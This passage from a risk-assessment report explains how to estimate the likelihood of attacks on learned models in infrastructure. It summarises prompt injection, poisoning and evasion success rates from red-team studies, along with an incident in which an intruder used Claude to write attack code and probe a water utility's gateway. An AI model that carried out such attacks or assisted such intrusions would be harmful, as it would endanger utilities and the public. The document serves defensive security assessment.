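Plants also have other alarms and staff who can notice problems. Hoque and colleagues used a simulated 118-node grid to test a second check, which compares the estimated state with the grid's normal patterns. It caught every attack that shifted the estimate by 0.05 degrees or more at each step, and 48% of those that shifted it by 0.02 degrees. A check that looked only for sudden changes caught 14% of the slowest attacks. In the real water incidents surveyed for the fluoride study, manual intervention had so far prevented contamination.

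### Why laboratory tests also flatter defences

Much of this research reuses a few recordings. A good result on SWaT covers only 36 attacks, recorded at one small plant in 2015. The way researchers divide a recording can also inflate a detector's score. If they shuffle the readings before splitting them into training and test data, almost identical neighbouring readings end up in both sets. On a public set of grid recordings, Hoque and colleagues measured a score of 0.96 with shuffling. It fell to 0.88 when they repeatedly trained on earlier data and tested on later data, and to 0.80 when they tested only on the final quarter. In these recordings, each kind of attack also came from a separate session, so the model may partly have learned to tell the sessions apart.

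Many tests use attackers who do not adapt. Arunkumar and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of the defences, and it defeated two alternatives to their own checks on about half of the sensor readings tested. In the nuclear simulation, attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in 8.7% of replayed sessions, the lowest rate of the four models. When the attacker wrote new messages in response to each model's actions, the rate was 37.5%, compared with 23.7% for GPT-5.4 mini. The two sets of sessions differ, so the mix of attacks may explain some of the gap. But an operator who relied on the replay alone would have chosen Claude Haiku 4.5, which did worse than GPT-5.4 mini against the live attacker.

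Most tests also stop once the model is trained, but a plant keeps changing and its operator has to retrain the model. Every retraining gives an attacker another chance to poison the model and makes the last security test less relevant. *Developing a Strong CPS Defender* (2025) presents its method as the first to update such a detector step by step while it is in use. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) had already examined detectors that keep learning, so the claim seems too strong, but it suggests that researchers rarely test them. Ozbek and colleagues kept their validation and test data clean, whereas an intruder in a real historian might corrupt those too and hide the damage.

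Thapa and colleagues describe a similar mismatch between research conditions and real conditions across infrastructure in general. There is no reason to expect the errors in the two directions to cancel out, because they affect different parts of the risk. Access and independent alarms mostly affect whether an attack starts and whether it causes harm, while old test data and attackers who don't adapt mostly affect how often the model gives a wrong output once the attacker has access.

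### What a measured success rate means

A success rate from an experiment estimates the conditional probability that the model fails, given that someone attempts the attack and already has the access the researchers assumed. An assessor needs three more figures to estimate the likelihood of a successful attack.

This example uses the island generator from earlier sections and some invented numbers. The chance that someone tries to falsify its sensor readings in a given year is 2%, and the chance that they gain control of the feed is 20%. An attacker who controls the feed fools the model 54% of the time, as in the engine experiment where a defensive prompt was the only protection. A fooled model leads to a breakdown in 25% of cases. The likelihood of a breakdown from this attack is therefore 0.02 × 0.20 × 0.54 × 0.25 = 0.00054, or about 0.05% a year. An assessor who entered 54% as the likelihood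 would overstate it by a factor of 1,000.

With the two added checks, the experimental rate was 12%, which would make the overall likelihood about 0.01% a year. That reduction is useful for comparing defences, but the likelihood still depends mostly on the 2% guess.

Each experiment leaves different steps for the assessor to estimate.

| Experiment | What the attacker already had | What must still happen before there is harm |
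|---|---|---|
| Xaviar and Ardakanian | Control of several sensor feeds and knowledge of how the detector links sensors | Something else causes the fault that the detector misses |
| Ozbek and colleagues | Ability to alter the training data | The operator trains a model on them, and someone then attacks the plant |
| Hoque and colleagues | Knowledge of the grid, control of measurements and access to the detector's scores | Staff or software act on the false state |
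| Chao and colleagues | Control of the weather data, and either the model's weights or the ability to query it | A blackout occurs, and the restoration plan has too little reserve |
| Arunkumar and colleagues | Ability to alter the procedures or the sensor readings | Nobody questions the work order, or its absence |
| Lee and colleagues | A way to send messages that the agents read | The plant's physical protection also fails |

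The assessor also has to check what the researchers counted. An F1 score is not an attack success rate, so a fall from 0.88 to 0.44 does not mean that half of all attacks succeed. Some success rates are per sensor reading, and others are per session or document. This matters because an attacker has to fool the model repeatedly to hide a worn bearing for a month, while a single false work order may be enough to take a generator out of service. Repeated attempts also change the odds of success, as calculated in a later section.

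An experiment is most useful to an operator when its assumptions match a threat on the operator's own list. Suppose the attacker in the experiment could query the model, but the operator's model accepts queries only from one internal server. The published success rate then applies only to an attacker who has taken over that server, and the assessor should write that condition next to the rate.

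## Why the likelihood of an attack on a learned model is hard to assign

Experimental success rates don't measure how often anyone will attempt an attack, and there are almost no recorded attacks on learned models in infrastructure from which to estimate this. This is partly why only one of the 17 US sector assessments that GAO audited gave a likelihood.

### The chance of an attempt and the chance of success

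As in the transformer example, likelihood is the chance that someone attempts the attack within the stated period, multiplied by the chance that the attempt leads to harm:

likelihood = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

Assessors should record the probability of an attempted attack separately from the probability that it succeeds, because very different situations can give the same product. A 50% chance of an attempt each year and a 2% chance of success give a likelihood of 1% a year, but so do a 2% chance of an attempt and a 50% chance of success. An operator can soon check an estimate of one attempt every two years against its own logs, but not an estimate of one every 50 years.

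| Evidence | Chance of an attempt | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on similar plants | Useful, but mostly about controllers and office computers | Shows which ordinary defences failed |
| Experiments on models | None | Useful, given the access the researchers assumed |
| The operator's own logs | Useful if staff can recognise an attempt | Shows which attempts the defences stopped |
| Surveys of practitioners | Weak | Weak |
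| Tests of AI as a hacking tool | Indirect, since cheaper attacks attract more attackers | Useful for the steps the AI can carry out |

The assessor has to specify what an attempted attack targets. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that CISA saw hostile activity against more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the water sector in July, most commonly through controllers connected directly to a cellular modem. That is about 0.2% of the roughly 50,000 small water utilities in the US per month, or 2.4% a year if every month were like July. The rate must be far higher for a utility with an exposed controller and lower for one without.

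But this figure is the chance of an attack on the plant. To get the chance of an attack on its learned model, the assessor has to multiply by the share of attackers who would target the model, and nobody has data on that share. If that share is 5%, the chance of an attack on the model is 0.12% a year.

The chance that an attack succeeds depends on how many tries the attacker gets. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites figures from AI developers showing that prompt injection succeeds about half the time when the attacker has ten tries. If each try had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 6.7%, since 1 − (1 − 0.067)¹⁰ ≈ 0.5, and an attacker with 50 tries would succeed about 97% of the time.

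In a plant, failed attempts can alert staff to an attack. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding within ten attempts. If staff notice one failure in five and lock the attacker out, that chance falls to 25%. The assessor therefore needs to know how many attempts were allowed when a published success rate was measured, and whether an attacker could make that many unnoticed.

### What an empty record can show

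Suppose 60 waterworks have each run a similar model for five years, and none has recorded a successful attack on it. Together they have 300 *system-years* of experience. If the likelihood of a successful attack is p per year and the system-years are independent, the chance of recording no successful attacks is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At p = 1%, that chance is about 5%. It would be lower still if p were above 1%, so 1% is the *95% upper bound* on the yearly likelihood. The bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of system-years, here 3/300.

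The 1% bound is an upper limit, and the true likelihood could be far lower. If it were 0.01% a year, the record would still be empty 97% of the time. For a failure that costs €2 million, the expected loss is €20,000 a year at 1% and €200 at 0.01%, and the assessor cannot tell from the empty record which is closer. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would require an empty record over 3,000 system-years, or 50 years at these 60 waterworks.

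The calculation also assumes that someone would have noticed any successful attack. If staff notice only one successful attack in five, the 1% bound applies to noticed attacks, and the bound for all successful attacks is about 5%. If staff can't recognise such attacks at all, the empty record is not evidence that they are rare.

### Attacks that look like ordinary errors

A learned model makes mistakes even when nobody attacks it. Suppose a leak detector misses 5% of leaks and the network has 40 leaks a year, so it misses two in an average year. If an attacker hides two more, the total rises to four. The detector would miss four or more in about one year out of seven without an attack, so few engineers would suspect one.

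Drift is another innocent explanation for a model's loss of accuracy, and CISA lists it among the main risks of using AI in OT. Engineers usually respond to such a loss by retraining the model on recent data. This may remove the effects of poisoning without anyone learning of the attack, or it may add more poisoned data.

Investigators may also start after the logs they need have been deleted. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a study of incident reporting for AI agents that draws on 23 experts, warns that the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short when an attacker compromises an agent in small steps. It also points out that the Act requires a report only when there is harm. If an engineer catches a poisoned model before it damages anything, the case may never enter an official record.

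The one-in-five figure is invented, and the real share is unknown. An operator could estimate its own share by having a tester alter some readings in an exercise and counting how many changes staff notice.

### What the incident databases contain

There seems to be no public record of a confirmed attack on a learned model that helps run a power grid, waterworks or railway. The closest well-documented case is probably one in ATLAS. It involved a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system and caused losses of more than $77 million, according to MITRE (2023).

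The attacks on infrastructure in the summer of 2026 were of a different kind. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) describes attackers who changed the water pressure in some US towns, and a break-in that led to a four-day shutdown of a British power plant. The known targets in the US attacks were controllers. Nobody has said publicly which devices the attackers reached in Britain.

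General incident databases contain fewer entries useful for estimating the likelihood of an attack than their totals suggest. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports from journalists, researchers and the public, held 1,366 distinct incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). These include alleged harms and near-harms of every kind. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, analysed the database's entries up to December 2024 and found that most public incidents concern harmful content, while researchers and AI companies concentrate on technical weaknesses.

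MITRE ATLAS labels each of its case studies "Incident" or "Exercise", and the exercises are tests by security teams, as Practical DevSecOps explains. EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* includes both when it says that ATLAS had 68 "real-world" case studies in August 2026. *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, by Grosse et al., combined earlier reports with newly collected cases and had only 32 AI security incidents. The published accounts often left out the company and what it used the AI for, so the researchers could not thoroughly investigate the attackers' motives, which an assessor would most like to know when estimating the chance of an attempted attack.

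None of these counts comes with the number of models in service, so they can't be converted to a rate. Thirty-two incidents would be alarming among a thousand models but negligible among ten million.

One explanation for the small numbers is that attacks are rare. Pustozerova and colleagues cite studies in which attackers overwhelmingly preferred cheaper and more reliable methods, such as phishing and stolen passwords. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) suggests that attackers may also have few opportunities, because companies give outsiders little access to their models.

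The other explanation is that attacks happen but aren't recorded in a database. Staff may mistake them for errors, and companies have reasons not to disclose them. Even well-meaning outsiders can struggle to report a weakness, since 36% of the 264 AI suppliers that Piao and colleagues examined had no channel for doing so. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, but they shift the estimate of likelihood in opposite directions.

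### What practitioners report

Surveys could reveal attacks that companies never publish. Two early studies are now mainly of historical interest. Kumar et al. (2020) interviewed 28 organisations and found that most of the engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure learned models. Grosse et al. surveyed practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) and found that evasion and poisoning occurred, though less often than ordinary security incidents.

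Newer academic evidence is limited. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed only 12 industry professionals. Companies that sell security products or advice produced most of the other recent figures, including those from Gartner (2025), IBM (2026) and a cloud security survey summarised in MEXC's *99% of firms report attacks targeting AI apps, services* (2026).

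| Survey | Who answered | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Kakkad and colleagues | 12 volunteers who saw a poster at a 2023 women's cybersecurity conference or a notice on a university's alumni board | People with a security background worried more about attacks on models |
| Gartner | 302 cybersecurity leaders in North America, Asia-Pacific and the region of Europe, the Middle East and Africa, March to May 2025 | In 12 months, 29% had an attack on their generative AI infrastructure, and 32% had one that used prompts |
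| IBM | 602 organisations, all of which had a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026 | More than 20% had a breach that targeted AI models or applications |
| MEXC | More than 2,800 security executives and practitioners in 10 countries | 99% had at least one attack on their AI applications and services in the past year |

Kroll, a risk consultancy, reports that 76% of businesses had a security incident involving AI within two years. The published percentages differ so much partly because an "attack" can be a hostile prompt that had no effect, while a "breach" means someone got into the system. None of the percentages separates incidents involving office chatbots from those involving models that control pumps.

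IBM's 20% figure is the easiest to misread, because every organisation in the sample had already had a breach. If 30% of all organisations had a breach in a year (an invented figure), 20% of those would be only 6% of all organisations. The most common causes were in the systems around the AI. Compromised applications, plug-ins and interfaces between programs accounted for 27%, and badly configured cloud services for another 27%. The same press release states that 62% of "AI-driven attacks" hit critical infrastructure, but those are attacks in which the attacker used AI, and the infrastructure includes banks.

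The trend is also uncertain. Alston & Bird, a law firm, notes that the share of companies reporting breaches of AI models and applications to IBM rose from 13% in 2025 to 21% in 2026. But Digital Watch's *AI breaches push data leak costs to new heights despite global decline* reports that another 8% did not know in 2025 whether they had had one. The true figure for 2025 could therefore have been anywhere from 13% to 21%, and some of the rise may come from companies getting better at detecting breaches.

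An assessor could use these surveys to argue that attacks on AI in offices are no longer unusual, but the surveys don't support a particular number for the likelihood of an attack on a maintenance model at a waterworks.

### Opponents who choose their targets

Attackers adapt to defences, so past attacks are a less reliable guide to future attacks than past bearing failures are to future bearing failures. If attackers leave learned models alone because stealing a password is easier, attacks on models could become more common when passwords become harder to steal.

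Suppose the chance that an intruder attacks a plant is 4% a year. Nine in ten intruders would use a stolen password to attack the controllers, and one in ten would attack the model, so the chance of an attack on the model is 0.4%. The operator then secures its passwords. Half of the intruders give up, and the rest attack the model. The plant is safer overall because the chance of any attack has fallen from 4% to 2%, but the chance of an attack on the model has risen fivefold. Assessors who rate each threat separately will miss this increase unless they revisit the other ratings after every major security improvement.

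Attackers can also change their plans during an attack. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes an intruder at the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, who was looking for data to steal and was using Anthropic's model Claude. After learning that the network had an OT interface, the intruder told Claude to attack it. An assessor who had classed the intruder as a data thief would have put the probability of an attempted attack on the plant near zero.

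### Models that change with each retraining

A security test applies only to the version tested. Suppose an operator retrains its model every quarter, and an evasion attack would work 5% of the time against each of the first three versions and 40% of the time against the fourth. A test of the first version gives 5%, and the average over the year is about 14%. An attacker who can try each version in private and wait for the weakest has a 40% chance. Retraining can also help the defender, since an attack prepared for one version may fail on the next.

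An operator may not know that the model has changed. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that a supplier's update can alter how an AI tool behaves without affecting the configuration record that US grid operators keep under their security standards, so their change procedures may miss the update.

Retraining also weakens the evidence from an empty record. If the 60 waterworks retrain every quarter, their 300 system-years cover 1,200 versions, and each current version is at most three months old. The record applies to today's models only to the extent that they share the weaknesses of earlier ones.

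### Shared models and false independence

The 1% bound also relied on the 300 system-years being independent. If the 60 waterworks buy their models from five suppliers, with 12 customers each, an attacker who compromises one supplier's update reaches all 12 of its customers at once. For this kind of attack, five suppliers over five years give only 25 independent supplier-years, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 11% a year.

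Large general-purpose models increase the dependence between sites. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone*, a US policy paper, notes that only a few companies build the models that other sectors rely on, so a weakness in one model can spread to everything built on it. Two waterworks with different suppliers could still use the same underlying language model. If they do, it would be a mistake to count them as separate evidence of safety, but the assessor may have no way to find out that they share a model.

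### How AI progress dates an estimate

Even a good estimate of an attack's difficulty can quickly go out of date. According to ARI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities in 2026, whereas a year earlier AI models were finding them in single and double digits. These flaws are in ordinary software, but most of the routes an attacker could take to a model's training data or sensor feed also run through ordinary software.

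Industrial equipment used to have some protection because few people understood it. An industrial security specialist told Sabin that attackers might have had to buy a controller or study its manuals. AI now does much of that work. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reports on tests in which Claude could help develop attacks on controllers that water utilities use. In August 2026, five US agencies warned of a campaign that used AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, against Siemens controllers, according to WaterISAC's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026).

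The security company Frenos measured how well ten AI models could plan attacks on industrial systems. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, gives the results of 2,520 attempts to produce a complete plan:

| Models | Successful plans |
|---|---|
| Three best models | About 90% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Three other frontier models | 17.9% to 31.9% |
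| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

*Open-weight* models are those that anyone can download. A company can monitor and block the users of a model it hosts, but not people who run an open-weight model on their own computers. The best open-weight model already did better than three that Frenos considered frontier models. An estimate meant to last several years should assume that open-weight models will reach the 90% level well within that time.

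Frenos gave the models information about the targets and tested only planning, and a plan can still fail. In Monterrey, Claude wrote a 17,000-line program for the intruder and identified the industrial gateway as a valuable target. It then tried common passwords on the gateway, but these failed because the utility had good passwords. AI had made an attempt more likely but, in this case, not successful. However, Frenos used fairly simple software to guide the models, so a skilled attacker could probably get better results from them.

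An attempt can become much more likely when attacks become easier to carry out. Suppose five groups in the world have the skill to falsify a generator's sensor readings, and each has a 0.2% chance of choosing a particular plant in a given year. The chance of an attempt that year is about 1%. If AI gives the same skill to 50 groups, each with the same 0.2% chance of choosing the plant, the chance of an attempt rises to about 10%, even though nothing at the plant has changed.

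If only the latest year at the 60 waterworks resembles the one ahead, 60 of the 300 system-years count as evidence, and the upper bound on the annual likelihood of an attack is about 5%. If staff also notice only one attack in five, the bound rises to about 24%, and the absence of recorded attacks is then very weak evidence that attacks are unlikely.

It is less clear how AI progress will affect attacks on learned models in particular. Better tools make these attacks easier, but they also make it easier to attack controllers directly, which may give attackers less reason to target the model. Defenders have the same tools, although only 18% of the organisations in IBM's study used AI agents to manage vulnerabilities.

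### Does every security estimate have these problems?

A sceptic could argue that these difficulties are not specific to AI. Security specialists have always had to rate rare attacks by secretive, adaptable people, and they still produce usable assessments. Gartner (2026) lists four "critical and unpredictable threats". Two are prompt injection and the compromise of AI applications, but the other two, deepfakes and software supply chain threats, do not require the victim to use a learned model.

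The sceptic is right about much of the list. The table separates what is general from what learned models add.

| Difficulty | With ordinary software | What a learned model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Few recorded incidents | Common for attacks that damage a plant | The record for infrastructure seems to be empty |
| Unnoticed attacks | Common, but intruders often leave altered files or strange connections | A wrong output can look like the model's normal errors |
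| Opponents who adapt | The same | Little |
| Changes over time | Updates can add flaws, but a patch usually closes a known one | Retraining can change the behaviour while the code stays the same |
| Shared suppliers | One flaw can affect thousands of customers | Models with different names may share an underlying model and its weaknesses |
| AI progress | The same | Little, apart from attacks that need expertise in machine learning |

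The difficulties peculiar to learned models are therefore mainly that attacks can look like errors and that retraining can change the model's behaviour. Assessors usually correct a poor estimate by counting incidents and retesting the system, and these difficulties make both methods less reliable. A successful attack may go uncounted because it looks like an error, and last quarter's test may not describe the retrained model. With ordinary software, an assessor can at least check whether a known flaw is still there.

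Assessors can use ordinary security evidence for the steps that attacks on models share with other attacks. For the island generator, they have some evidence on how often intruders get into a utility's office network and how often stolen passwords work. They have to guess whether an intruder would then target the maintenance model, and whether anyone would notice. If they estimate each step separately, readers can see which numbers are based on evidence.

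## Methods for rating likelihood with little data

After splitting an attack into steps, an assessor still needs a likelihood figure, or at least a grade, for the steps that have no evidence. The assessor can use attack-potential ratings and red-team tests to estimate how easily an attack would succeed, and adversarial risk analysis to estimate what an attacker would choose to do. Expert judgement can supply either estimate. Consequence-first methods mostly avoid the need to rate likelihood.

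### Attack potential

*Attack potential* is a score for the effort an attack needs. The Common Criteria evaluation method (2022), which laboratories use to test the security of IT products, calculates this score by adding up points for five factors.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for a fortnight and 4 for a month, then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for two to six months, and 19 for anything longer |
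| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited or unnecessary 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

A total of 0 to 9 means that an attacker with *basic* potential could succeed. A total of 10 to 13 means that the attack needs *enhanced-basic* potential, 14 to 19 *moderate*, 20 to 24 *high*, and 25 or more *beyond high*. If the window of opportunity is too short for the attack to work, the assessor records it as infeasible instead of scoring it.

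These points come from the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 18045. The current edition, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (ISO/IEC, 2026), came out in May. Its list of main changes covers terminology and evaluators' tasks but not the points. ISO (2026) offers the new edition for free, so an assessor can check the table before using it.

Suppose an intruder wants to replace the weights of the island generator's maintenance model with a version that does not flag failing bearings. An expert would need a month to prepare the new weights. The attack also requires design documents that the supplier shares only under a non-disclosure agreement (restricted knowledge), less than a day of access to the update server (easy) and an ordinary computer. The assessor then scores the attack again for an attacker with AI help, which lets someone who is proficient but not an expert prepare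 the weights in a week.

| Factor | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | One month: 4 | One week: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge | Restricted: 3 | Restricted: 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 14, moderate | 8, basic |

Some methods get a likelihood grade by reversing the attack potential scale. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) describes five grades of feasibility, from 5 for attacks that need only basic potential to 1 for those that need more than high potential. On that scale, help from AI raises the attack on the generator from 3 to 5.

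The evidence for such a large drop is indirect because it concerns ordinary software. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that Claude Code, a programming agent, can write and run attack scripts that unskilled people used to need a programmer to write. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* suggests that novices gain more than others, although half of the participants with AI access met refusals. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery* supports a lower score for time. Preparing false weights may not have become easier to the same degree, so an assessor can score the attack with and without the drop and treat the difference as uncertainty.

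The method's main fault is that it measures how much effort an attack takes but not whether anyone will attempt it. The Common Criteria's own guidance says it is difficult to derive a probability of attack from an attacker's motivation, except at the extremes. An easy attack on a model that no one has much reason to target can be less likely than a hard attack on a model that an island's power supply depends on.

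The points are also less reliable than they look. The Common Criteria describes them as "not mathematically proven" and lets evaluators adjust them to the technology. The original score of 14 is barely moderate, and changing easy access to unlimited access would lower it to 13, one grade down. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) applies the car industry's version of the table to an attack that disturbs a chip with an electromagnetic pulse. The same attack received all four possible ratings, depending on who the attacker was and whether someone had already published the method. The car's owner has unlimited access, which scores 0 points, while a stranger who must remove and replace a part unnoticed scores 10. Assessors should therefore record the date and the assumed attacker with every score. Breier and Hou also give a chip no credit for resisting a physical attack until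 there is evidence that it does. This would be a good rule for suppliers' claims that their models are robust.

Attacks with several steps are also hard to rate, because scoring each step separately can understate the difficulty of the whole attack. *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026) describes a break-in to the protected area of a phone chip that used four vulnerabilities in sequence. Under a related scheme for smartcards, finding and developing each one scored only 6 to 8 points, although the whole chain was hard. O'Donoghue, who chairs an industry group of attack specialists, adds that people apply the smartcard scheme in places it was never meant for, and lists AI agents as a new topic for rating an attacker's time. For the generator, the assessor should score the whole path by adding up the time for every step and taking the highest level of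 expertise that any step requires.

The table has no entries specific to learned models either. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25959 Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, a proposal for a new standard, says that the table cannot be applied to deep learning without changes or extra guidance. The proposal would express the factors in terms that researchers already report, such as whether the attacker has the weights, how much computing time the attack takes and how many queries it needs. About 2,750 papers from 2022 to 2024 had "adversarial attacks" in the title, and these terms would help laboratories decide which published attacks to test. The standard was still a working draft in March 2026, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *Liaison Statement* (2026), and it is mainly about image recognition. Until a similar standard exists for sensor data, two assessors can easily disagree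 about what "restricted knowledge" of a pump model means.

### Risk matrices

A *risk matrix* combines a grade for likelihood and a grade for impact into a level of risk. It needs only these two grades, so a team can rate fifty threats in an afternoon. The smallest useful matrix has one cut-off for likelihood, here 10% a year, and one for impact, here $1 million.

| | Loss below $1 million | Loss of $1 million or more |
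|---|---|---|
| Chance of 10% or more | Medium | High |
| Chance below 10% | Low | Medium |

Suppose one attack has a 9% chance of causing a $10 million loss, and another has an 11% chance of causing a $1.1 million loss. The matrix rates the first "medium" and the second "high", so the operator addresses the second attack before the first. But the first has an expected loss of $900,000 (0.09 × $10 million), over seven times the second's $121,000 (0.11 × $1.1 million).

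This happens because the grades record only which side of a cut-off a value is on. More grades make the errors smaller, but some pairs of risks will always fall on opposite sides of a cut-off. Risks in the same cell can also differ greatly. A 90% chance of losing $50 million is rated "high", as is the 11% risk, but its expected loss is about 370 times as large.

Risk matrices most often rank risks wrongly when the severe events are also rare, because the severity grade rises as the likelihood grade falls. Attacks on infrastructure tend to be both severe and rare. Even so, Camacho, Couce-Vieira and colleagues (2024) found in *A Cybersecurity Risk Analysis Framework for Systems with Artificial Intelligence Components* that most approaches to AI risk remained qualitative and often used only a matrix.

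Fixed rules for grading likelihood can make the result worse. Breier and Hou show that two of the three example methods in the car industry's security standard rate every attack that requires physical access as "very low". Under those methods, an open maintenance port that exposes a key shared by a whole fleet gets the same risk level as a key inside a tested security chip. A waterworks with a similar rule would give its lowest grade to an attack in which someone climbs the fence of an unattended pumping station and rewires a sensor.

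A matrix is still good enough to separate the threats that need more work from those that clearly don't. The team should define each grade as a range of numbers, keep its original estimates, and compare expected losses for risks near a cut-off.

### Success rates from red-team tests

A *red team* attacks a system with its owner's permission. If the team makes 500 attempts and 10 succeed, the success rate per attempt, p, is about 2%. A real attacker may try many times, so the assessor needs the chance of at least one success in k attempts.

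One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attack attempt independently has a p = 2% chance of success, the probability that at least one of k = 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%. If the operator locks the account after ten attempts, the probability falls to about 18%, so limiting attempts can reduce the likelihood of a successful attack more than a small improvement in the model.

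Independence means that one failure doesn't change the probability that the next attempt will fail. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) warns that the formula may not hold when attackers adapt or requests differ in difficulty. Attackers who learn from their failures succeed more often than the formula predicts, while repeated attempts succeed less often than predicted when some requests are harder than others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for that older model from the security company Gray Swan, which show how large the gap between predicted and actual success can be.

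| Attempts | Measured success | Formula with p = 4.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

Suppose an attacker could ask a maintenance assistant for many harmful actions. Half of the actions succeed on 4% of attempts and the other half never succeed, so the average success rate is 2%. An attacker who needs one particular action and tries it 100 times has a 98% chance of success if it is one of the vulnerable ones and no chance otherwise, or about 49% overall. An attacker who will accept any harmful action, and picks a new one at random for each of 100 attempts, has the 87% chance of at least one success that the 2% average implies.

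*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) generalises this by letting the success rate vary between requests according to a beta distribution with parameters α and β. The average rate is α/(α + β), and the simple formula holds with that average when every attempt uses a new random request. When all N attempts use the same request, the chance that they all fail shrinks only in proportion to N^(−α) for large N. If α is small, some requests will still not have succeeded after thousands of attempts. An assessor should therefore ask whether the attacker needs one particular effect on the plant or would accept any.

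The measured rate also depends on how the testers count. If a red team tries ten harmful goals ten times each and achieves three of them once each, the rate is 30% per goal but 3% per attempt, and only the per-attempt rate belongs in the formula. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) adds that the rate can change even when the attacks and the model's answers stay the same, because some test programs judge success by looking for keywords and others use a language model. In a plant, testers can avoid much of this variation by counting a physical result, such as a work order that went out with the wrong urgency.

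An attack success rate applies only to the model and setting in which it was measured. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted programming environment, even with 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. Buyers can't always get such numbers. VentureBeat later found that Anthropic published rates for several numbers of attempts, OpenAI published a single score, and Google published no prompt injection test for Gemini 3.

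After 6,000 prompt injections failed in one test, the software developer Willison (2026) warned that someone with a better method might still get through. By the rule of three from the previous section, 6,000 independent failures put the success rate below 0.05% per attempt with 95% confidence. At a rate of 0.05%, 1,000 attempts would have a 39% chance of at least one success. The 0.05% limit also applies only to attackers like those in the test.

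### Structured expert judgement

Red teams can't test whether a criminal group will become interested in a particular generator. Somebody has to judge how likely such steps are. *Structured expert judgement* collects several people's judgements without letting the most senior person decide the result. A common version, the *Delphi method*, works as follows.

1. The assessor writes a precise question, such as "Of 100 intruders who control the data transfer server, how many would alter the vibration readings?"
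2. Each expert privately gives a best estimate and a range that they are 90% sure contains the true value.
3. The experts see one another's figures and reasons, without names, and revise their own.
4. The assessor combines the final figures and records the disagreements.

The method for combining the experts' answers can change the likelihood estimate considerably. If three experts answer 2, 5 and 40, the average is about 16, roughly three times the median of 5. Before choosing between the average and the median, the assessor should find out why one expert said 40. That expert may have assumed that the server also holds the model's documentation, in which case the others may want to change their answers.

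Experts are *calibrated* if their 90% ranges contain the true value about 90% of the time. Psychologists have found since the 1970s that most people's ranges are much too narrow, and expertise in the subject often helps little. Weather forecasters are well calibrated about the chance of rain, probably because they find out the next day whether it rained. Someone who estimates how likely attacks on pump models are may never find out how accurate the estimate was. The OWASP vote described earlier is another reason for caution, since the recorded incidents didn't support the practitioners' first choice.

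The assessor can measure calibration by asking experts for 90% ranges on 20 questions whose answers are known but which the experts are unlikely to have looked up. A calibrated expert's ranges would contain fewer than 15 of the true answers only about 1% of the time, so an expert who scores 11 should widen their ranges or get less weight. Roger Cooke's *classical model* sets the weights by a formula that rewards both accuracy and narrow ranges. Good test questions are hard to find because they have to concern ordinary security, where answers exist, and an expert who knows how often passwords leak may still be a poor judge of attackers' interest in learned models.

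### Simulation over ranges

A single figure doesn't show how uncertain the experts were. In a *Monte Carlo simulation*, the assessor enters a range for each step. A program then draws a random value from each range, multiplies the values together, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a spread of likelihoods.

Suppose the experts put the yearly chance of an attempt on the generator's model at 0.2% to 5%, with a middle value of 1%, and the chance that an attempt causes a breakdown at 2% to 50%, with a middle value of 10%. Both are 90% ranges, and within each, double the middle value is as likely as half of it. Multiplying the middle values gives 0.1% a year. The simulation gives a 90% range of about 0.01% to 1% and an average of about 0.25%. For a €2 million breakdown, the expected loss is about €5,000 a year using the average, compared with €2,000 using the middle values alone. The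 average is higher because it is pulled up by the few combinations in which both chances are high.

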